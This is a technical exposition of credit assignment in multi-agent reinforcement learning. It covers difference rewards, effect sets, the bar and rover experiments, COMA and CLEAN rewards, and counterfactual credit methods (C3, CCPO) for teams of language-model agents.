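Suppose a router in a data network can send a packet through an idle machine, where it will take 2.5 seconds, or through a busy one that already holds one packet. Each packet at the busy machine takes as many seconds as there are packets there. A router rewarded only for its own packet's speed chooses the busy machine, because 2 seconds is less than 2.5. But the total delay is then 4 seconds instead of 3.5. A difference reward whose default is to send nothing favors the idle machine, because it penalizes the router by 3 seconds for the busy machine and 2.5 for the idle one.

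Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, show that even routers that minimise the delay of all current traffic can do badly over time, because their current choices can delay packets that have not yet arrived.

The same difficulty arises for the rovers if rover 2 waits to see where rover 1 goes and then takes the other site. Suppose rover 2 can also observe a small site worth 2 on its way to X, and rover 1 cannot reach that small site. If rover 1 goes to X, rover 2 goes to Y and G is 13. If rover 1 goes to Y, rover 2 observes both X and the small site, and G is 15. The principal therefore wants rover 1 to go to Y.

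| Method of computing rover 1's reward | Rover 1 goes to X | Rover 1 goes to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only rover 1's action from the record | 13 − 3 = 10 | 15 − 12 = 3 |
| Re-run the day without rover 1 | 13 − 12 = 1 | 15 − 12 = 3 |
| Delete rover 1's action and everything rover 2 did in response | 13 − 0 = 13 | 15 − 0 = 15 |

The first method rewards the wrong choice. It credits rover 1 with the value of X, but the term it subtracts still includes rover 2's response, which depends on what rover 1 did. The other two methods are factored.

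Re-running the day gives the true effect of removing rover 1, but the designer has to know what rover 2 would have done alone. This requires a model or simulator of the whole system, and a separate run for every agent. Wolpert and Lawson point out that this may take too much computation to be practical.

### Effect sets

The third method avoids re-running anything. Wolpert and Tumer define an agent's effect set as everything that would later change if the agent chose differently now. It can include later states of both the agent itself and other agents. The designer takes the record of what happened, replaces every item in the effect set with a fixed value (called clamping), and computes G for the altered record.

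Wolpert and Tumer prove that the resulting reward is factored:

g_i = G(actual history) − G(history with agent i's effect set clamped)

Clamping replaces every item that the agent's choice can influence with a constant, and by definition the agent cannot influence the rest. G of the clamped history is therefore the same whatever the agent does, so it is a valid D(b).

The characterisation of factored rewards also extends to systems that change over time. In these systems, the increasing function of G may depend on anything outside the agent's effect set.

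The clamped history may be physically impossible. In the rover example, rover 2 disappears from the record without any cause. This doesn't matter, because the clamped history is only used to compute a number the agent cannot change. The designer needs G, the actual history, and a list of what the agent can influence, but doesn't need a model of how that influence works.

The list has to cover everything the agent's choice could influence in any possible history. If it included only what the agent influenced on this occasion, the agent could change the subtracted term by changing what is on the list.

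Clamping too little can therefore stop the reward from being factored. Clamping any set that contains the effect set keeps the reward factored, but clamping more than necessary can make it less learnable. If the designer clamps everything, the subtracted term is a constant, and the agent is left with the team reward and all its noise. This happened in the last row of the table, where the effect set included both rovers. A distant third rover that didn't react to rover 1 would stay unclamped, so its finds would still cancel.

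The designer can sometimes shorten the list of items to clamp. Wolpert and Tumer note that the designer can usually leave out items that have no effect on G and groups of items whose effects on G cancel out. Agents with nearly the same effect set receive nearly the same reward and act as a small team.

Designers often have to guess the effect set. They commonly guess that an agent's choice mainly affects its own future, so they clamp only the agent's own later states. Wolpert and Tumer also suggest revising the guess while the system runs, by observing which later states are correlated with the agent's choices. Estimating the counterfactual term from partial data introduces further errors.

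Wolpert and Lawson found a cheaper way to get the same answer as a re-run in systems where effects simply add up. Suppose each agent's first action is a number a_j, and the final state is

s = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + a_N c_N

where c_j is a fixed list of the effects of one unit of agent j's action. Without agent i, the final state would have been s − a_i c_i. The designer can therefore observe s, subtract one term and compute G for the result. This requires knowing c_i, and the formula doesn't hold when actions interact, although Wolpert and Lawson extended the method to quadratic systems and proposed an approximation for more general ones.

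### The bar-attendance experiment

The bar problem tested whether a guessed effect set is good enough. It is a version of a puzzle by the economist W. Brian Arthur, in which people decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded.

In the version that Wolpert and colleagues ran with 168 agents and seven nights, a night with y visitors was worth

α y exp(−y/c)

to the group. The value is highest when y = c, and c was 6. The number of agents was four times what it would take to put six on every night, which means that somebody always has to be on a crowded night.

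In one setting, all seven nights counted equally, with α = 1. In the other, only one night counted, with α = 7.

Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for each night. After every visit, it moved that night's estimate towards the reward it had just received. It chose nights with higher estimates more often, and its choices became less random over time. All the agents used the same learning settings, and the results were averages over 50 runs.

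The experiment compared the team reward, a difference reward with staying at home as the default, and a reward that divided each night's value equally among its visitors. For the difference reward, Wolpert and Tumer assumed that an agent's choices affected only its own later choices. This is not quite true, because an agent's visit changes the rewards of others on the same night, which may affect their later choices. They expected the system to be close enough to factored anyway.

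The rewards lead to different outcomes when all nights count equally, as the calculation below shows. Suppose 24 agents attend each night and one considers switching to another night, which would then have 25.

| Reward | If the agent stays | If the agent switches |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.0183 | 0.0155 |
| Difference reward | −0.058 | −0.052 |

With equal shares, the agent stays where it is, because its share is always higher on a quieter night. The agents stay evenly spread, and every night is overcrowded. With the difference reward, the agent switches to the busier night, because one more visitor does less harm there than on the night it left. This switch raises G by about 0.006. As more agents do the same, they gather on one night and leave the others with about six visitors each.

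Systems using the difference reward and systems using the team reward both eventually reached the best outcome. Those using the team reward took 1,250 weeks when only one night counted, five times as long as those using the difference reward, and 6,500 weeks when all nights counted, more than 30 times as long. With equal shares, G was low and fell over time. When only one night counted, every agent had an interest in attending that night.

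When all nights counted, the typical weekly G at week 2,000 was 6.01 for the team reward, 13.05 for the difference reward and 3.25 for equal shares, out of a possible 13.24. The team reward system was less than a third of the way through its learning and still progressing slowly towards the best outcome, whereas the equal-shares system was stuck.

Wolpert and colleagues also varied the number of agents in the one-night setting. The team reward did well with few agents and worse as the number grew, while the difference reward's performance hardly changed. Equal shares did poorly however many agents there were.

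The 1999 experiment used the same degree of randomness in choosing nights for every reward. In later bar experiments, Wolpert and Tumer found that the best setting for the team reward was about ten times higher than for difference rewards, so the shared setting may have put the team reward at a disadvantage. But the team reward still did much worse in the later experiments, where each reward had its own best setting.

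### Testing different defaults

The 1999 experiment used only one default. *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) compared three: staying at home, attending every night, and attending a seventh of every night. Sixty agents each chose one night a week, with c = 3. The results were averaged over 100 runs of 500 weeks each.

All three difference rewards are factored with respect to the weekly objective, so any difference in performance between the defaults must come from how easily the agents can learn.

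The choice of default made a large difference. The system quickly reached the best possible outcome with the average default, and quickly reached a good but slightly worse one when the default was staying at home. When the default was attending every night, the system did about as badly as with the team reward.

The formula for the every-night default helps to explain this. The agent's actual visit and its fictional visit on the same night are identical, so that night drops out of the calculation. The reward is what remains:

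Σ [φ(x_k) − φ(x_k + 1)], summed over the six nights the agent did not attend

where x_k is the attendance on night k and φ(y) is the value of a night with y visitors. The agent has to work out the value of its own visit from the attendance on six other nights, all of which depend on what everyone else did. When staying at home is the default, the other six nights drop out instead.

The ranking depended on how many nights each agent attended. Wolpert and Tumer also tested versions in which agents chose among seven attendance patterns, with the number of nights per pattern fixed at between two and six. They adjusted c to keep the level of crowding similar. The average default did well in every version, and staying at home became slightly worse as the number of nights increased. Attending every night improved until, at six nights, it matched the average default. The two defaults are almost the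 same in that version, since an agent that attends six nights out of seven has an average of 6/7 per night, compared with 1 for attending every night.

These results suggest choosing a default close to what the agent normally does. Removing the agent altogether isn't necessarily the best choice, though it may be a natural one. Wolpert and Tumer see this as a shortcoming of the economic approach of charging agents for their effects on others, because that approach ignores noise.

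The average default worked well even though the experimenters used a crude version of it. According to their theory, they should have subtracted each agent's own recent average action. Instead, they assumed throughout that all agents chose every pattern equally often, which they expected to be more accurate early in learning, before agents settled into different habits.

The average default was also less sensitive to the learning algorithm's settings. It performed well over a wide range of randomness in the agents' choices and got worse only when they chose almost at random. The stay-at-home default worked well over a narrower range of settings, and the every-night default and the team reward were more sensitive still.

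However, the better default, the average, requires more information. Each agent needs to know the attendance on all seven nights, which somebody has to collect and send out. If the default is to stay at home, an agent needs to know only how many people came on the night it attended.

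## Approximating the reward when agents see only part of the system

Computing an exact difference reward takes more information than most agents have. It requires the formula for G, or a simulator that can compute it, and the joint state, which includes what every agent did and where it was. It also requires evaluating G again for each agent, so thirty rovers need 31 evaluations per step instead of one. When a system leaves a complete text record, the designer may be able to replay it with one agent changed, but a group of rovers with short-range radios has no such record.

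When an agent sees only part of the system, designers can approximate its reward by leaving out what the agent cannot see, guessing the missing information, or learning it from data. Each method adds error to the reward, and some of these errors are much worse than others.

### Harmless and harmful errors

Suppose an agent receives its exact difference reward plus an error, e(a, b). When it compares two actions, the gap in its reward is

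[G(a, b) − G(a′, b)] + [e(a, b) − e(a′, b)]

If the error is the same for both actions, the second bracket is zero and the reward is still factored. The error can still vary with b, which usually makes the reward noisier. If the error depends on the agent's own action, the reward ranks the two actions wrongly whenever the second bracket has the opposite sign to the first and is larger in magnitude.

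For example, when rover 2 is at Y, G is 10 points higher if rover 1 goes to X than if it goes to Y. An error that subtracts 7 points from rover 1's reward at both sites leaves this gap unchanged, but one that subtracts 10 points at X and adds 3 at Y changes the gap to −3, so rover 1 learns to go to Y.

Random errors with the same average for every action are also fairly harmless. They can reverse a single comparison between actions, but their effect on comparisons averages out over many trials. An error in G itself is a separate problem because it affects even an exact difference reward.

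### Leaving out or guessing the hidden agents

Tumer and Agogino, in *Overcoming Communication Restrictions in Collectives*, compared four ways to compute a difference reward for an agent that can observe only some of the other agents. The agent can leave out the hidden agents or estimate their actions. It can use either method in both terms of the difference reward, or only in the subtracted term if somebody broadcasts the true value of G.

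The table applies the four methods to rover 1 when it cannot see rover 2. In the rows with a guess, rover 1 always assumes that rover 2 is at X.

| Rover 1's reward | (X, X) | (Y, X) | (X, Y) | (Y, Y) | Factored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact difference reward | 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| True G, rover 2 left out of the subtracted term | 10 | 13 | 13 | 3 | Yes |
| True G, rover 2 guessed in the subtracted term | 0 | 3 | 3 | −7 | Yes |
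| Rover 2 left out of both terms | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 | No |
| Rover 2 guessed in both terms | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | No |

Both methods that use the true G are factored, because the only error is in the subtracted term, which rover 1 cannot change. But they can be very noisy. If rover 1 sees no other agents, the method that leaves out hidden agents gives it the team reward. A distant third rover's finds would remain in G, and a poor guess would not remove them from rover 1's reward.

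Using the same assumption about rover 2 in both terms removes this noise because the assumption cancels. But the reward then no longer responds to what rover 2 is doing. Leaving rover 2 out of both terms gives the local reward, which is wrong when rover 2 is at X. Assuming that rover 2 is at X gives the right ranking when it is there and the wrong one when it is at Y.

Tumer and Agogino require that, in the method that combines the true G with a guess, the agent's action must not influence the guess. Rovers can easily violate this condition. A rover that estimates the whole group's positions from the rovers within radio range can change the estimate by driving somewhere else, which makes the subtracted term depend on its own action.

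A test of the four methods used a congestion game similar to the bar problem, in which 100 agents each chose a resource that worked best with five users. Each agent could see a fixed fraction of the others and scaled up the number of users it saw to estimate the total. Using estimates in both terms gave the best results at most levels of communication, up to 75% closer to the best possible outcome than the other methods. When less than about 10% of agents were visible, using the true G worked better.

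More communication sometimes made things worse. When agents used the true G and left hidden agents out of the subtracted term, the group did worse with 50% of agents visible than with 5%. The subtracted term was too small to matter at 5%, but at 50% it was large and still far from the correct value, so it added noise instead of removing it.

Leaving hidden agents out of both terms gave the worst results. With 70% of agents visible, performance rose at first and then fell as learning continued. The reward was easy to learn but poorly factored, so the agents learned to increase their own rewards in ways that hurt the system's performance.

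Agents can also form teams to share what they see. *Handling Communication Restrictions and Team Formation* (Agogino and Tumer, 2006) reports that this raised G by a further 25% when communication was severely limited.

### The thirty-rover experiments

Agogino and Tumer tested a partial difference reward in their 2005 rover study. All thirty rovers started near the centre of a 100-by-115-unit area and moved for 15 time steps per episode. The closest observation of each site was worth the site's value divided by the squared distance to the rover, with distances under 5 units counted as 5.

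Each rover had eight sensor readings, two for each quarter of its surroundings. The first measured the value and closeness of the sites in that quarter, and the second measured the closeness of other rovers. A small neural network turned these readings into a movement, to which the simulation added 10% noise. The learning algorithm made random changes to the network's weights and selected among the results after each episode.

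One environment was fixed, with the fifteen low-value sites always to the left of the rovers and the single high-value site to the right. The other changed, with 100 equally valuable sites newly arranged at random in each episode, so the rovers had to learn a general way of responding to their sensors instead of a route to particular places.

The study compared the team reward, the local reward, the exact difference reward, and a difference reward that included only rovers within 10 units. The last used about 3% of the information on other rovers' locations that the exact version needed.

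| Reward | Fixed environment | Changing environment |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby-only difference reward | Best | Second |
| Exact difference reward | Second | Best |
| Team reward | Third, with slow learning | Third, with poor results |
| Local reward | Last, after fast early learning | Last, getting worse with learning |

The nearby-only reward can credit a rover for approaching a site that a distant rover already covers. Suppose a rover is 20 units from a site worth 10, and a second rover is 8 units from the site on the far side. The two rovers are 28 units apart, too far for the first rover's reward to include the second. If the first rover moves to 10 units from the site, its computed reward for the site rises from 0.025 to 0.1. The site's contribution to G stays at 0.156 because the second rover is still closer. If the move also loses less than 0.075 elsewhere, the first rover's reward rises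 while G falls.

In return, the reward contains no noise from distant rovers. Agogino and Tumer measured both effects before training, using the degree of factoredness and the learnability ratio. In the fixed environment, the nearby-only reward was more learnable than the exact one when a rover was close to sites, where its choices matter most. The nearby-only reward was still reasonably factored, so they correctly predicted that it would do better than the exact reward.

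In the changing environment, the nearby-only reward was not significantly more learnable than the exact one, so learnability did not compensate for its lower factoredness. The changing layouts probably also made errors harder to avoid, because they kept putting rovers in different situations. In a fixed layout, a wrong comparison does no harm if it concerns a place the rovers rarely visit.

A map of the fixed environment shows why the local reward did badly even there. Between the two groups of sites lay a band where the local reward mostly moved in the opposite direction to G. Rovers learning from it tended to stay on whichever side they reached first, even when crossing would have helped the group. With the nearby-only reward, the band had two gaps through which rovers could cross. In the changing environment, the local reward often moved in the opposite direction to G in the areas that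 mattered most, and rovers that learned from it did worse than rovers moving at random.

### Learning the objective from one agent's experience

The methods so far assume that the agent knows the formula for G. *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues, 2016) removes this requirement. Each agent receives only a broadcast value of G and learns to predict that value from its own state and action. Its reward is the broadcast value minus the value it predicts for a default state and action.

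In a bar problem with 1,000 agents, this reward produced almost ten times as much G as the team reward. It eventually matched the exact difference reward, though learning took longer. In a rover problem, it reached 88% of the exact reward's performance with 10 rovers and 79% with 100, which was 23% and 49% better than the team reward. The researchers also ran the trained policies on five real robots, with people standing in for the sites. The robots observed nine of the ten people, then all ten after the people had moved.

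Colby and colleagues write that the approximation is no longer guaranteed to be factored. They found that the learned prediction moved in the same direction as G in 94% of sampled cases with 10 rovers and 78% with 100. But these percentages describe the prediction, not the reward the agents received, which was the true G minus the prediction for a fixed default. As long as that prediction stays the same when two actions are compared, the reward ranks them exactly as G does.

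For the same reason, it is unclear why the reward did so well. If the default is fixed, the subtracted term at any given moment is a single number, which cannot cancel the noise from other agents. Measured by the learnability ratio, the reward is no better than the team reward. It may have done well because subtracting a running estimate of G keeps rewards close to zero, which helps some learning algorithms even when it does not help the agent isolate its own contribution.

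### Removing the noise from exploration

Learning agents sometimes try random actions to find out whether they are any good. These actions are noise for the other agents and can also teach them the wrong policy.

Suppose rover 2 has settled on X but picks a site at random on half of its trips, so it goes to Y a quarter of the time. If rover 1 goes to X, the average G is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 13 = 10.75. If it goes to Y, the average is 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 3 = 10.5. Rover 1 therefore learns to go to X. When rover 2 stops exploring, both rovers are at X and G is 10 instead of 13. An exact difference reward doesn't prevent this, because its averages rank the two sites in the same order as G's.

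Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect in *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning*, using agents that explored 10% of the time during training. After training, the group did best when about 10% of the agents still acted at random, and worse when none did.

CLEAN rewards avoid the problem by making exploration private. Every agent takes the action it currently thinks is best. It then calculates what G would have been if it had taken some other action, c, and subtracts what G would have been under a default action, c′:

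C_i = G(c, b) − G(c′, b)

Here b contains only the other agents' best-known actions. The reward is factored with respect to c, but computing it requires every agent's actions and the formula for G. Colby and colleagues therefore replaced both terms with predictions that each agent learned from its own actions and the broadcast value of G.

Errors in these predictions can distort how an agent ranks its actions. The agent collects data only on the actions it takes, so its prediction for an action it rarely takes may be badly out of date, and the error then differs between actions.

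In one test, up to 5,000 agents each controlled a faulty sensor and decided whether to switch it on, aiming to make the sensors' errors cancel. The approximate CLEAN reward beat both the team reward and the exact difference reward at every group size tested. In one version with 1,000 agents, the approximation achieved 98% of the exact CLEAN reward's improvement over the difference reward.

In a second test, 1,000 agents each chose a number, and G depended on how close their total was to a target. When each agent had 15 options, the approximate CLEAN reward reached 94% of the exact version's performance and clearly beat the difference reward. With 10 options, it reached only 75% of the exact version's performance and 78% of the difference reward's. Random choices disturb the total less when there are fewer options, so there was less exploration noise to remove and the prediction errors mattered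 more.

The approximate version sometimes beat the exact one. With exact CLEAN rewards, many agents could discover the same improvement privately and all switch at once, which might lower G. The agents' differing prediction errors spread these switches out over time.

### Counterfactual baselines from a learned critic

With the move to larger neural networks, researchers began to train a critic, which is a network that predicts the total future reward, Q, from the current state and everyone's actions. The critic can use information from the whole system during training, and the agents do without it afterwards. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, used such a critic to compute a version of the aristocrat utility. In their method, COMA, agent i learns from

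A_i = Q(s, a, b) − Σ p(a′) Q(s, a′, b)

where s is the state and p(a′) is the probability that the agent takes action a′. The network outputs a value for each of the agent's possible actions at once, so this needs no extra simulations.

COMA avoids the aristocrat utility's self-consistency problem by using a policy gradient, an algorithm that adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that followed. If D is any term that does not depend on the agent's action, its average effect on the adjustment is

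Σ p(a) ∇log p(a) D = D Σ ∇p(a) = D ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. Even a completely wrong D therefore leaves the average adjustment unchanged, although it makes individual adjustments noisier. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) gives the same condition, and recent work such as *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) still relies on the version in which D depends only on the state.

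The proof covers errors in the subtracted term, but COMA's critic also estimates Q(s, a, b), and errors in that estimate can depend on the agent's action. Suppose the critic predicts 14 for (Y, Y) instead of 3, and is otherwise correct. When rover 2 is at Y, the critic's estimate for Y is then 1 point higher than for X, so rover 1 learns to make the wrong choice.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit could see only as far as it could shoot. They could not compute exact difference rewards because they could not freely rewind the game to try a different action. The table compares the average win rates of COMA, a similar method that used the same baseline for all agents, and a simple hand-written rule.

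| Team | Shared baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 83% | 87% | 35% |
| 5 marines | 71% | 81% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 39% | 47% | 63% |

COMA did better than the shared baseline on every team, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap for all except the wraiths. It also did worse than the hand-written rule on the mixed team.

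### Later findings about COMA

Later papers disagree about which source of variance COMA reduces. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) found that COMA reduces the variance from other agents but leaves a large variance from the agent's own exploration. *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that COMA's baseline fails when the variance comes from other agents' exploration.

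The rover example shows how both can be partly right. Subtraction can remove effects that are the same whatever rover 1 does, such as a distant rover's finds, but it can't remove rover 2's effect on which site rover 1 should choose.

Kuba and colleagues also derived the baseline that minimises the variance of the policy adjustment. COMA's baseline is the average that minimises noise in the reward, which doesn't necessarily minimise that variance. A practical version of the new baseline made training more stable and improved results for COMA and another common algorithm.

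A more serious problem arises when agents see only part of the system. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves that a critic using only the true state, and not what the agents have observed, can bias the policy gradient by an unlimited amount. COMA's original convergence argument holds only if the agents can observe everything.

For example, suppose a rover has to look over a ridge before it can choose the right site. Looking doesn't change where the sites are, so a critic that receives only the state gives the same value whether or not the rover has looked, and may undervalue looking. This error depends on the agent's own action. Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and the agents' histories of observations and actions. They found no significant difference between critics on most common benchmarks,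 but noted that in many benchmarks the agents can observe too much for the error to matter.

### Learning a model of the reward

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) uses a network that predicts only the immediate team reward. This is easier to learn than Q because the correct answer does not change as the agents' policies change. The first term of the difference is the team reward the agents actually received, and the network estimates only the average subtracted from it. For a single step, errors in the network therefore cannot change the average policy adjustment.

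Castellini and colleagues extend this proof to sequences of steps, but the extension has a gap. Each agent learns from the sum of its difference rewards from the current step onwards, so the subtracted terms include predictions for later states, which the agent's current action can change. Even with a perfect network, each later difference reward averages zero under the agent's own policy, whatever state the group has reached, so on average the agent gets no credit for bringing the group to a better state. The same problem arose when the designer deleted only rover 1's action from the record of the day. COMA avoids this problem because Q already includes later rewards.

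The method still did well in two simulated tasks. In one, rovers spread out over a grid to cover landmarks. The learned version matched a version that used the exact reward formula when there were three rovers, and with more rovers it did worse than the exact version but better than COMA. The team reward depended on current distances to the landmarks, so a rover could do well by looking only one step ahead. In the other task, where predators had to keep a moving prey in sight, the learned version's performance stayed close to the exact version's as the group grew, while COMA sometimes did worse than agents learning independently from the team reward.

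The network's accuracy largely matched these results. Its errors stayed small in the predator task but grew with the number of rovers in the landmark task, especially for combinations of positions and actions that were rare in training. Computing a difference reward requires predictions for these combinations, because it involves estimating what would have happened if the agent had done something it usually doesn't do.

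Castellini and colleagues also introduced errors into the subtracted term. Symmetric random errors mostly cancelled out, but replacing some of the values with zero distorted the difference rewards considerably, particularly in the landmark task, where nearly every value mattered.

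## Rewarding members of a team of language models

Language-model agents cooperate by writing messages to each other. For example, one agent drafts a plan, another carries it out, and a third checks the answer. Often the only score is whether the final answer was right. A team reward gives every agent that score, which is a noisy measure of each agent's contribution because it also depends on what the other agents did.

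The teams can be large. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites the company Moonshot's report that its Kimi K2.6 system coordinates up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. Even a single agent's run can be long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software-engineering agent that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. Common training methods spread one score evenly over all of these tokens, so a wrong tool call on turn 3 gets the same credit as the correct actions that follow it.

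COMA, the method with a learned critic, averages over all the actions an agent could have taken. In a team of language models, an action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list. But if the team communicates only through text, and the record contains everything each agent reads, the designer can cut the record off just before a message, insert a different one, and run the remaining agents again. This is not possible with a rover that has driven to site X, because it cannot return to that morning and drive to Y under the same conditions.

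In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) turn this into a training method called C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. Of the 84 entries in Zhang's May 2026 survey of agent teams, only C3 explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for individual messages.

### C3 step by step

C3 gives each message a credit in four steps:

1. Run the team with its current policies and save the record up to the message in question.
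2. Have the same agent write n alternative messages from exactly the same context.
3. Insert each alternative at the saved point and let the rest of the team finish. Do this c times and average the final rewards.
4. Subtract the average reward of the other alternatives.

Suppose language models control the two rovers. Rover 1 announces where it is going and goes there, and rover 2 reads the announcement before choosing a site. The table shows three possible announcements with four continuations each.

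| Rover 1's message | G in each continuation | Average | Average of the others | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm taking X." | 13, 10, 13, 10 | 11.5 | 11.75 | −0.25 |
| "I'm taking X, so please take Y." | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| "I'm taking Y." | 13, 13, 3, 13 | 10.5 | 12.25 | −1.75 |

Rover 1 goes to X after either of the first two messages, so these messages earn different credits only because they affect rover 2 differently. A method that held rover 2's action fixed would not count that effect. Training then makes the second message more likely and the third less likely.

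The subtracted term comes from messages that the agent sampled independently of the one receiving credit, so it has the same role as D(b) in a difference reward. On average, the credit equals

Q(a) − V

where Q(a) is the expected final reward after message a, and V is the expected final reward over all the messages the agent might write at that point. This is the aristocrat utility, except that C3 runs the alternatives instead of predicting their value, and the result includes everything later agents do in response. C3 also keeps the policies frozen while it computes a round of credits, which avoids the self-consistency problem. The credits are correct only for the later agents' current policies, so C3 has to compute new ones after each update.

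### What the record has to contain

The method depends on one condition. Restarting from the record must give the same probabilities of later messages and rewards as restarting from the complete state of the system. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **Recorded:** the record includes everything that affects the rest of the run, and the restart restores it.
- **Resampled:** some part is random, and the restart draws it again from the correct distribution. The credit is still right on average but noisier.
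- **Hidden:** something that affects the rest of the run is neither in the record nor drawn again. The guarantee then fails.

In their own experiments the condition holds by construction, because each agent's input consists of the task, earlier messages and fixed templates. To meet it, a team with tools must also log the inputs, outputs, versions and side effects of every tool call, and record any long-term memory and decisions about which agent acts next. Restoring the text does not undo actions such as deleting a file or sending an email.

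Zhang's survey of credit assignment proves that hidden state can, besides adding noise, make it impossible to tell from logs whether a credit is positive or negative. For example, suppose an agent queries database A on half of its runs and database B on the other half, based on something the log does not record, and every run succeeds. Perhaps A always works and B would have failed on the runs where the agent chose A, in which case choosing A is worth +1/2 on average. Or perhaps B always works and A would have failed on the runs where the agent chose B, in which case choosing A is worth −1/2. Both cases produce identical logs, so collecting more of them cannot show which is true.

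Feeding recorded text back into a model isn't quite the same as resuming the model where it stopped, because small numerical differences can change what it writes next. Zhang recommends repeating the same restart and measuring how much the results vary.

### How many continuations a credit needs

With no hidden state, the only error left is sampling noise. Let σ² be the variance of the final reward after a given message. The average over c continuations has variance σ²/c, and the average of the n − 1 other alternatives has variance σ²/(c(n − 1)). The variance of the credit is the sum of the two. If the designer spends B = nc continuations on this message, it is

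σ²n² / (B(n − 1))

If the answer is right half the time, σ² is 0.25. With four alternatives and four continuations each, the variance is 0.25 × 16 / (16 × 3) = 0.083, so the standard deviation is 0.29, which is large. Measuring a 10-point gain in the chance of success with a standard deviation of 5 points would take about 530 continuations. Training can use much noisier credits because it averages over thousands of problems.

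Unlike the formula for a team reward, this formula has no term for the number of agents. Chen and colleagues checked it on six teams whose runs contained two to ten messages, and the observed variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted variance.

Longer runs are still harder. A fixed budget has to cover more messages. Eight alternatives spread over five messages average fewer than two per message, so there may be nothing to compare. The choice of an early message can also matter less to the final answer. To measure this, Chen and colleagues gave each team's opening message four alternatives with four continuations each, split the continuations into two halves, and checked whether the alternatives ranked in the same order in both.

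| Team | Variance in true value between alternatives | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of 2 agents | 0.077 | 0.64 |
| 2 agents taking 2 turns each | 0.031 | 0.46 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.28 |
| Chain of 3 agents | 0.014 | 0.16 |
| Chain of 5 agents | 0.011 | 0.15 |
| Chain of 10 agents | 0.003 | 0.01 |

In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, and almost any restatement works. Ranking its messages as reliably as those in the two-agent chain would take roughly a hundred continuations per alternative in each half, instead of two.

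### C3 against a learned critic

Chen and colleagues compared C3 with a critic, a small language model trained to predict the reward that follows each message. They trained the critic on 400 decision points from the two-agent chain and tested both methods on 100 others. As a reference, they ran 16 new continuations of every alternative. C3, with four continuations of its own, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, and the critic had 0.29. Two independent sets of 16 continuations had a rank correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest score it could have reached. The critic still scored lower than C3 when given two or four times as much training data, but it needs no continuations once it is trained.

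They then trained a two-agent team on maths problems, in which one agent wrote a plan and the other wrote the answer. They compared C3 with MAPPO, which uses a learned critic, and MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems, teams trained with C3 scored 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO, averaged over five training runs. The 8.28-point gain over MAGRPO had a 95% interval of 7.48 to 9.08. On the other three benchmarks, the differences between C3 and MAGRPO were not statistically significant, though two of those benchmarks left little room for improvement.

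In this test, no message could be longer than 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, the team scored 88.5% on MATH500 before training, 88.9% after MAPPO and 89.5% after C3. Much of the 8-point gain may therefore have come from learning to finish within a tight limit. Across four benchmarks, C3 added 2.26 points at the longer limit and MAPPO added 1.17, but each figure comes from only one trained model.

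C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO at the longer limit. MAPPO ran the team eight times per problem, for a total of 16 messages. C3 generated two plans and four answers to each plan, for a total of ten. Each plan's four answers also served as the continuations that determined its credit.

### Removing an agent instead

Removing an agent altogether gives a counterfactual that takes less compute. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, with a method called CCPO. A Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the score of the joint answer minus the score the Solver gets when it answers alone. This is a difference reward in which the Thinker's default action is to write nothing.

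In the rover example, suppose that without rover 1, rover 2 would go to X and G would be 10. The three messages in the table then earn credits of 1.5, 3 and 0.5. These are in the same order as under C3, but all are positive, even the credit for the third message, which is worse than what rover 1 usually writes.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, removing an agent shifts every credit at a decision point by the same amount, and that using more continuations does not reduce the shift. The ranking of the agent's messages at that point therefore stays the same. But the shift differs between decision points, so comparing credits across agents can mislead. For example, if only one agent can submit the answer, the team always scores zero without it, and even its poor answers may earn more credit than another agent's best advice.

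They measured the shift on 150 problems with a three-agent team and rewards of 0 or 1. The shift's average size was 0.20 at the 52 points where later agents relied most on the message and the alternatives differed in value, and 0.135 elsewhere. Some of this is sampling noise, since each estimate came from a few runs.

CCPO mostly avoids this because it compares each Thinker reward with those from other runs on the same problem, which cancels the shift. But the comparison also cancels most of what the solo runs could contribute. The Solver's average score when it works alone doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so only the random variation in each solo run remains. If the team and the Solver alone each succeed half the time, subtracting a solo run's score doubles the variance of the Thinker's reward, from 0.25 to 0.5. Li and colleagues prove that their credit can have lower variance than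 the shared reward, but they compare it with a shared reward from which nothing is subtracted, and the standard training algorithm they use already subtracts an average.

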